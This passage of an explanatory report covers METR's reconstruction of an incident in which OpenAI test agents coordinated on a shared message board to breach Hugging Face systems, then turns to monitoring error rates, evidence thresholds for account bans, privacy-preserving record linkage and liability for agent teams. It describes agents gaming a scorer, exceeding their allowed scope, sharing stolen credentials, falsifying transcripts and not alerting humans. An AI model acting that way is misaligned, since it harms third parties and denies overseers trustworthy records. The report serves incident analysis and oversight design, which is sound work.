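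To put the actions in order, METR had to estimate when each one happened. It found the moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking the clock, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent checked the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 40 steps between, the tenth step would get the time 10:05. METR tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and errors are probably larger where an agent seldom saw a clock. Such errors could place a reply before the message it answers, which would mislead anyone tracing the attack backwards.

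### How much the agents shared a purpose

METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to guess their motives from their actions. For 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, METR had a language model label the reasons each one gave, often several per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer (the program that marks the test) or gaining access to it | 97 |
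| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the solutions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave the same explanation. METR's analysis suggests that about 60 percent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents could already work out the answers they had to submit, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's account is more plausible than Hugging Face's,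 but it is not firmly established because METR did not inspect the labels behind these figures in detail and found the two motives hard to separate.

The evidence that the agents knowingly worked together is much stronger. They exchanged credentials and results. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

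An overseer could reasonably treat the attack as one campaign, though the agents had not planned it when they started the board. They shared the aim of passing an impossible test, and the attack grew out of that. Only a quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

By METR's count, about 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the board never took part in the attack, many of them presumably because they had stopped before it began. An overseer who assigned every user of the board to the campaign would have wrongly included those 500 or so agents.

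### Who did what

No single agent ran the whole campaign. The agent that started the board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. METR calls this second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. While active, PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, most of them about fooling the scorer. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

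The main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, including JAN183411 and LILY, divided the work into "lanes". PHASEONE[big] was not one of them. All eleven leading coordinators that METR identified had stopped by early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents shut down at once for reasons METR doesn't know. The remaining agents continued into the next day, so identifying a leader would not have been enough to stop the campaign or find all of it.

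About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running here without its usual safeguards. Sol agents produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, or about 10 percent. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, then 35 of those 122 agents attacked, or 29 percent, compared with about 62 percent for the research model. The gap may be due more to when the agents ran than to how willing they were to attack.

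OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to the research model and a few smaller actions to Sol. In one of those actions, a Sol agent used a credential it had found on the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A different agent had stolen the credential, and the board is the only link between the theft and the use.

### Limits of the reconstruction

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, for most of its analysis. The model made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

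The agents had also falsified some of the records. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they developed ways to make the transcripts show a false command or result. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". METR says false outputs appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true only if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the conflict is unresolved.

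Other gaps come from how the investigation was set up. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding system to alter the board, though METR considers it unlikely that they did.

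In July, SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's account with scepticism until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face's records and the transcripts that METR read now provide good support for the account's main claim, that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The evidence for the agents' motives and the exact division of work comes mainly from OpenAI's data and an unreliable analyst.

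### Which records would have shortened the search

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders came across it again in June. But when agents took over the shared service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. A shared case file might have helped them more than another log.

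After 16 July, the quickest way to connect the cases would probably have been for Hugging Face to send distinctive details of the attack to the main AI vendors. The name of a malicious dataset would have worked much like a canary, because OpenAI could have searched its transcripts for it. Hugging Face would have had to ask several vendors, and their searches might still have found nothing if the agents had used an open model. Even the Organization 1 account or the Artifactory hostname could have connected the cases without another alert, but it isn't clear when Hugging Face found either.

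OpenAI could also have searched without any help. On 17 July it asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data. It could also have checked whether its agents had been attacking Hugging Face that week, because the evidence was in its transcripts. Searching for "Hugging Face" alone would have returned a lot of ordinary work, but the disclosure had described agents that seemed to run on security research software, and that detail would have narrowed the search to OpenAI's hacking tests.

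The later reconstruction was slowed mainly by the lack of message authorship and exact times in the records. According to Willison, agents posted to the July message board through a part of Artifactory that required no login, so no credential showed which agent had written a message. An instance number passed along with every request, like a trace identifier, would have identified the author. METR also had to estimate times because the transcripts did not record them exactly.

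### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI is extending its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding, to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check sequences of actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts will reach someone at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

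OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack, and the company does not report a false alarm rate.

OpenAI is also introducing a shared minimum standard for monitoring across its research systems, covering identity and access, network traffic and the systems that control other machines. It is adding sensors to the machines that run agents, decoys that raise an alert when something touches them, and a tool for finding and stopping tests by task or type of agent. New escalation rules, which might have changed the decision on 27 June, will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

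The plan doesn't mention giving each agent its own identity on shared services. It covers notifying companies affected by OpenAI's agents, but doesn't set up a way for a victim to ask OpenAI whether unidentified agents belong to it.

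## Deciding what a link is strong enough to justify

An overseer who has linked several accounts to a harmful plan still has to decide what to do about the people who hold them. Large vendors face this decision so often that even a small error rate affects many innocent customers.

### What a small error rate does at scale

The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. Suppose a vendor handles 10 million harmless conversations a day. The monitor would interrupt

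10,000,000 × 0.0147 = 147,000

of them every day, and at that setting it would still miss about a third of the campaigns.

Long harmless sessions are more likely than average to trigger a false alert, because the monitor checks them more times. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) includes harmless test sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If a monitor checks such a session 500 times, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alert, about 5 percent of these sessions will trigger one.

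The vendor could add another review after the language model review already included in the 1.47 percent. Suppose the new review wrongly upholds the flags on 5 percent of harmless conversations and wrongly clears 10 percent of harmful ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, only 7,350 false alarms remain. But if catching each campaign depends on a single flagged conversation, the share caught falls from 65.8 to about 59 percent.

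But a second model may well misjudge the same conversations as the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine language models the same labelling task. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, more than 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

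If two reviewers have false-positive rates a and b, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of harmless conversations that both flag is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a = 0.0147, b = 0.05 and r = 0.39, this is about 1.1 percent. The last column below assumes a person spends ten minutes on each false alarm and works eight hours a day.

| Second review | False alarms left per day | People needed to check them |
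|---|---|---|
| None | 147,000 | 3,063 |
| Errors unrelated to the monitor's | 7,350 | 153 |
| Errors correlated at 0.39 | About 110,000 | About 2,300 |

The 0.39 figure comes from a task unrelated to misuse, so the correlation in misuse reviews could be quite different. Using another company's model as the second reviewer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. A second reviewer probably adds most when it examines evidence the first one didn't have, such as whether a self-described security tester has a contract.

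### Matching the response to the evidence

An overseer can set a bar for each response by comparing two kinds of harm. Let F be the harm of acting on a false link, M the harm of failing to act on a true one, and p the probability that the link is true. Acting does less harm on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

Keeping a stranger's logs for another month does little harm, but losing a fraudster's logs may end the case. If the loss is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance that the link is true is enough to justify keeping the logs. If wrongly suspending an account is as bad as wrongly leaving it open, suspension requires a 50 percent chance. If publicly naming the wrong company is 19 times as bad as failing to name the right one, naming a company requires a 95 percent chance. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but writing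 them down shows where they disagree.

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Harm if the link is false | Harm of holding back if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs longer | One weak correlator, such as a shared network block | The vendor keeps a stranger's data | Routine deletion destroys evidence |
| Ask a person to review | Several correlators, or a rare one | An employee reads private conversations | Nobody notices the campaign |
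| Slow the accounts | A reviewer finds the link likely and the work suspicious | Honest work is late | The campaign continues at full speed |
| Suspend the accounts | Signs of harm, and a link for each account that innocent causes don't explain | A business loses a tool it depends on | More people become victims |
| Tell other companies | The same, with details they can check themselves | The mistake spreads | The operator moves to another vendor |
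| Name the operator publicly | Separate evidence of who controlled the accounts | Lasting damage to a reputation | Other victims don't recognise the operator |
| Go to court | Original records, a documented search and tested error rates | An innocent person may lose the case | Victims get no compensation |

Urgency reduces the evidence needed for some actions more than others. If the linked sessions concern a dangerous pathogen instead of an invoice, the vendor can reasonably suspend accounts on evidence that would normally justify only a review. Publicly naming the operator wouldn't stop the work any sooner, so it should still require almost as much evidence as usual.

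The method also depends on accurate probabilities. In the earlier record-linkage example, a score of 99.8 percent fell to 0.13 percent once the calculation accounted for colleagues who share a card and an office. An overseer who trusted the first figure would have concluded that the link met all three thresholds calculated above.

Each account needs its own assessment, because a grouping can look more certain than it is. If ten accounts each have a 95 percent chance of belonging to a campaign, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten belong is only about 60 percent.

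A milder response can sometimes provide evidence for a stronger one. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) suggests slowing a group of suspicious accounts during randomly chosen periods to see whether their work moves elsewhere. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. Twelve weekly periods also take nearly three months, which is too slow for most frauds.

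However, investigators can lose evidence when a vendor suspends accounts, because the operator learns which accounts the vendor has found. Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. If the harm isn't urgent, a vendor may learn more by preserving the records and waiting to suspend the accounts.

The wording of public statements should match the evidence. In its September report, Anthropic calls one set of criminals "suspected" affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. It says its attribution of a Russian espionage operation is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to a group called Midnight Blizzard, which is a weaker claim than saying the actor is Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who ran it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team.

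### Innocent reasons for a link

Khilar studied whether a vendor could find campaigns from customers' questions alone, using about a million messages from the public WildChat collection. Ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign therefore escapes notice unless it looks more unusual than every honest group active that week.

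One innocent activity, testing a model on a standard set of school maths problems, was impossible to tell apart from distillation. When three or ten accounts did this, they triggered the main detector in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as a real campaign did.

When that detector did catch a campaign, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. The list is therefore a good starting point for a reviewer but a poor basis for a mass ban. Precision would probably be lower in practice, because campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the test accounts. When campaign accounts made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms.

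Some causes are easy to check once someone thinks of them:

| Innocent cause | What the accounts share | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared office | Network, card and working hours | Whether the company confirms that both users work there |
| Reseller | Card and servers | Whether the reseller's logs show separate customers |
| Prompt template | Long passages of identical text | Whether the text is public or comes with a product |
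| Classroom exercise | Topic, wording and deadline | Whether a course set the task |
| Testing a model | Thousands of similar questions | Whether they come from a public test set |
| Authorised security test | Attack steps and a target | Whether the target confirms the contract |

The investigator should find the target's address independently before making contact, because a fraudster can supply a fake contract with a fake phone number on it.

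How much ordinary users coordinate also changes over time. Khilar's measure of this coordination roughly doubled between two periods of the chat data. In an earlier test, thresholds set once from the first weeks of data raised false alarms in 12 percent of later weeks, instead of the intended 1 percent. A vendor that calibrates its detector during the summer holidays may flag students in the autumn.

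### Evidence that someone planted

An operator could also create a misleading link on purpose. Stolen API keys make the victim look like the culprit, whether or not the thief intends it. Using someone else's name is even easier than stealing a key. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report registered a web address that imitated the French national police and used it for a shop selling stolen card data. An investigator would be unlikely to suspect the police of running the shop, but might have suspected an ordinary company if the address had imitated its name instead.

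Operators may also be able to influence which accounts a detector finds. In one of Khilar's tests, five of 50 campaign accounts sent the most distinctive questions, and a detector flagged those five but none of the other 45. If the five had used stolen keys, the vendor would have suspended the victims and left the campaign running. Concentrating the distinctive questions in a few accounts did not affect a version of the detector that gave each account equal weight.

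Even a canary can point to the wrong person. It shows that an account's agent read a text, but someone who suspected a trap could have forwarded that text to a stranger. The investigator still has to check whether that account's agent did anything for the fraud.

For each link, an investigator should ask who else could have created it. Anyone can copy a public prompt or imitate a company's name. It is much harder to fake years of ordinary account activity, or to make stolen money arrive in a bank account that the suspect controls and spends from. Evidence from a party outside the dispute, such as a bank, is particularly useful here.

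### What a user needs to contest a finding

Suppose a vendor bans the florist whose leaked key served the invoice fraud. If the notice mentions only a policy violation, she may look through her own conversations, find nothing wrong and have no idea what to dispute. To make a useful appeal, she needs:

- the times and types of the actions behind the decision
- the kind of link, such as a shared key or card, if the vendor relied on one
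- a copy of her own records, which the vendor should preserve until the dispute is over
- a reviewer who can remove the false link as well as the ban
- a correction to any company that received the finding

If she had the session times, she could show that the sessions ran while her shop was closed and that her own computer never made the calls. The same evidence could get her banned again the next week unless the reviewer also removes the link.

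Detailed explanations would also teach fraudsters what to change to avoid detection. A vendor can reduce this problem by telling the user what kind of link it found and showing the exact detection rule only to an independent reviewer or a court. The florist would then know enough to investigate her key.

Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, but they have to log in with the banned account to reach it, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The page lists repeated policy violations, unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as possible reasons for a ban. It also says that consumer plan users banned for violating the usage policy can still export their data.

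Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of appeals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The rise in successful appeals may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Neither percentage is an error rate, because only about 3.5 percent of bans led to an appeal. Innocent users may give up without appealing, and an operator with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. The figures also don't separate bans based on links between accounts from other bans.

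### Comparing records without revealing them

A vendor has to process everyone else's records to find a few linked accounts. This can expose innocent people even when the links are correct. Someone might keep one account for work and another for questions about an illness, and linking them would reveal to a reviewer a connection that person wanted to keep private.

*Private record linkage* lets organisations compare encoded records without exchanging the originals. Ordinary hashes work only for exact matches, so many systems use a *Bloom filter*, a row of bits that all start at 0. *Privacy-preserving Deep Learning based Record Linkage* (2022) describes software that splits a name into short overlapping pieces, uses several hash functions to turn each piece into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1.

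Suppose two vendors compare the cardholder names Smith and Smyth, using a row of 20 bits and two hash functions:

| Piece | Positions | In Smith | In Smyth |
|---|---|---|---|
| sm | 3, 11 | Yes | Yes |
| mi | 7, 15 | Yes | No |
| it | 2, 18 | Yes | No |
| th | 5, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| my | 1, 15 | No | Yes |
| yt | 6, 14 | No | Yes |

Each name sets eight bits to 1. The two names share five of these bits, including position 15, which matches only by coincidence. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of shared bits divided by the total number of bits set by both names, here 2 × 5 / (8 + 8) = 0.625. The vendors can see that the names are similar without sending each other the names themselves.

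The encoding still leaks information because a common name produces a common pattern. An attacker who knows which names are frequent can guess which names the frequent patterns represent. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) tested whether the original values could be recovered and found that Bloom filters gave the least privacy of the methods it compared.

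*Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) points out that one such attack needs a very similar set of unencoded records, which limits its practical use. This limit is less reassuring for AI vendors, since competitors probably have many of the same customers.

Putting a whole record into one filter makes individual values harder to recover but also makes matching less accurate. A person who has moved may get the same score as a stranger with a slightly different name and birthday. An overseer who uses a combined filter also loses the separate match weights that make a shared card count for more than shared working hours.

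### Looking at groups instead of people

A vendor can also look for patterns in summaries of many conversations. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, works in four stages, as described by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*:

1. A small language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. The software groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
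3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each group.
4. Another model grades the description for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more passes.

Such a system might reveal a sudden wave of nearly identical requests, as in distillation, without showing an analyst who sent them. It wouldn't help with the invoice fraud, because six sessions are too few to form a group and would be hard to pick out from thousands of ordinary letters and spreadsheets. Once the vendor finds a suspicious group, someone has to open the underlying records before acting against any account.

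The summaries aren't completely safe to publish either. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. They used invented medical chats and assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and nearly all of its confident answers were correct. The minimum group size gave little protection because the attacker's conversations filled the group.

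Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it gave outside researchers access to the system in a pilot, and reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an outsider who adds large numbers of conversations. The objection is fair because some operators already control many false accounts, though nobody has shown the attack on the live system.

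Restricting employees' access to the data helps whichever method a vendor uses. Reviewers could first see only which fields match, and open names or conversations only if the case requires it. A second employee could approve each wider search, and an outside auditor could check a log of who searched for what. These rules make it harder for an employee to look up an ex-partner or a critic unnoticed, though they don't reduce how much data the vendor holds.

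### Sharing findings between vendors

The main channel for sharing information between leading AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the forum to share information about Chinese distillation, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

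The agreement is voluntary and defines threats in terms of unauthorised access to AI models or manipulation of them. That definition fits a network of accounts used for distillation well, but it may not cover someone who uses a model to forge invoices. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues for keeping information sharing separate from incident response and from reporting incidents to authorities, because a mechanism meant to do everything may be too broad to act on.

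The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share certain information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It also exempts the sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies must make reasonable efforts to remove personal information that isn't needed to describe the threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Network addresses used in an attack would probably qualify for these protections, but a list of customers suspected of ordinary fraud might not.

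These protections will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews the law, which has lapsed and been renewed several times since 2025. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. If the law lapsed, companies could still share information, but they would face more legal risk.

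Other privacy laws limit what vendors can exchange. In the European Union, a vendor needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation to pass on personal data. American communications law restricts when some providers may voluntarily disclose the content of customers' messages. Pfefferkorn argues that this law covers hosted AI models. If it does, a vendor would need to qualify for one of its exceptions to disclose that content voluntarily.

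Sharing findings can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one vendor warns another about an account, and the second vendor suspends it because of the warning. If the first vendor then treats the suspension as confirmation, it has counted its own suspicion twice. A warning should state what the sender observed, how confident the sender is and where the information came from. The recipient can then search its own logs for the same invoice or code and decide for itself.

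### Who is responsible when no agent had the whole plan

In the invoice fraud, the man had the whole plan even though no agent did, so he is clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when neither a person nor an agent planned the harm, as with the householder's network in Arbel and colleagues' story. Someone may still have to pay for the damage, and a case can be made for holding different parties liable.

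One view is that the operator should be liable, because the operator gave the agents a job and benefits from it. Victims also have a better chance of finding an operator than of proving a fault inside a model. But the householder only agreed to a faster internet connection and could hardly have foreseen what seventeen copies of an assistant would do. An operator may also have too little money to compensate anyone.

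Others would hold the developer responsible, because it trained the model and can change how the model reacts when it notices a problem outside its task. Changing the model would also reach every customer. The developer can answer that it didn't choose how a customer divided the work, and that the same model might have acted responsibly if it had worked alone.

The deployer is often also the operator, but the two differ when a company builds a service from agents and sells it to customers with their own accounts. That company designed the team of agents and could have tested it as a whole. But it may know little about the model inside, and a customer may use the service in a way the company didn't expect.

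*Aligning AI Teams* offers some evidence about which of these parties could have prevented the harm. In the hospital task, averaged over the models, software written by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than software written by a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed the danger and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. These behaviours therefore statistically explained 84 percent of the difference.

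Many agents had kept to their assigned part. That is usually what people want from an agent, but here it left no one responsible for the safety of the whole system. The remedies that worked best, a safety lead and written requirements, changed how the team was organised rather than the model. In a separate test, teams wrote business proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of command wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

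These results support holding the deployer responsible for how it organises a team, because the same model behaved better or worse depending on how the team was organised. They also support holding the developer partly responsible. The difference in behaviour between a single agent and a team varied unpredictably across models and tasks, so a deployer can't judge a team from the developer's tests of a single agent.

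The evidence is too weak to decide a lawsuit. On a second programming task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged from the transcripts what the agents had noticed and done. Both tasks also had goals that no solution could meet all at once, so teams may look worse than they would in ordinary work.

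In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them and started the agents, so all of these arguments lead to the same company. When the roles belong to different companies, dividing liability fairly depends on records of who split up the work, what each agent received and who could have stopped it. Before the agents start, a deployer can make this much easier by naming a person who answers for the whole result.
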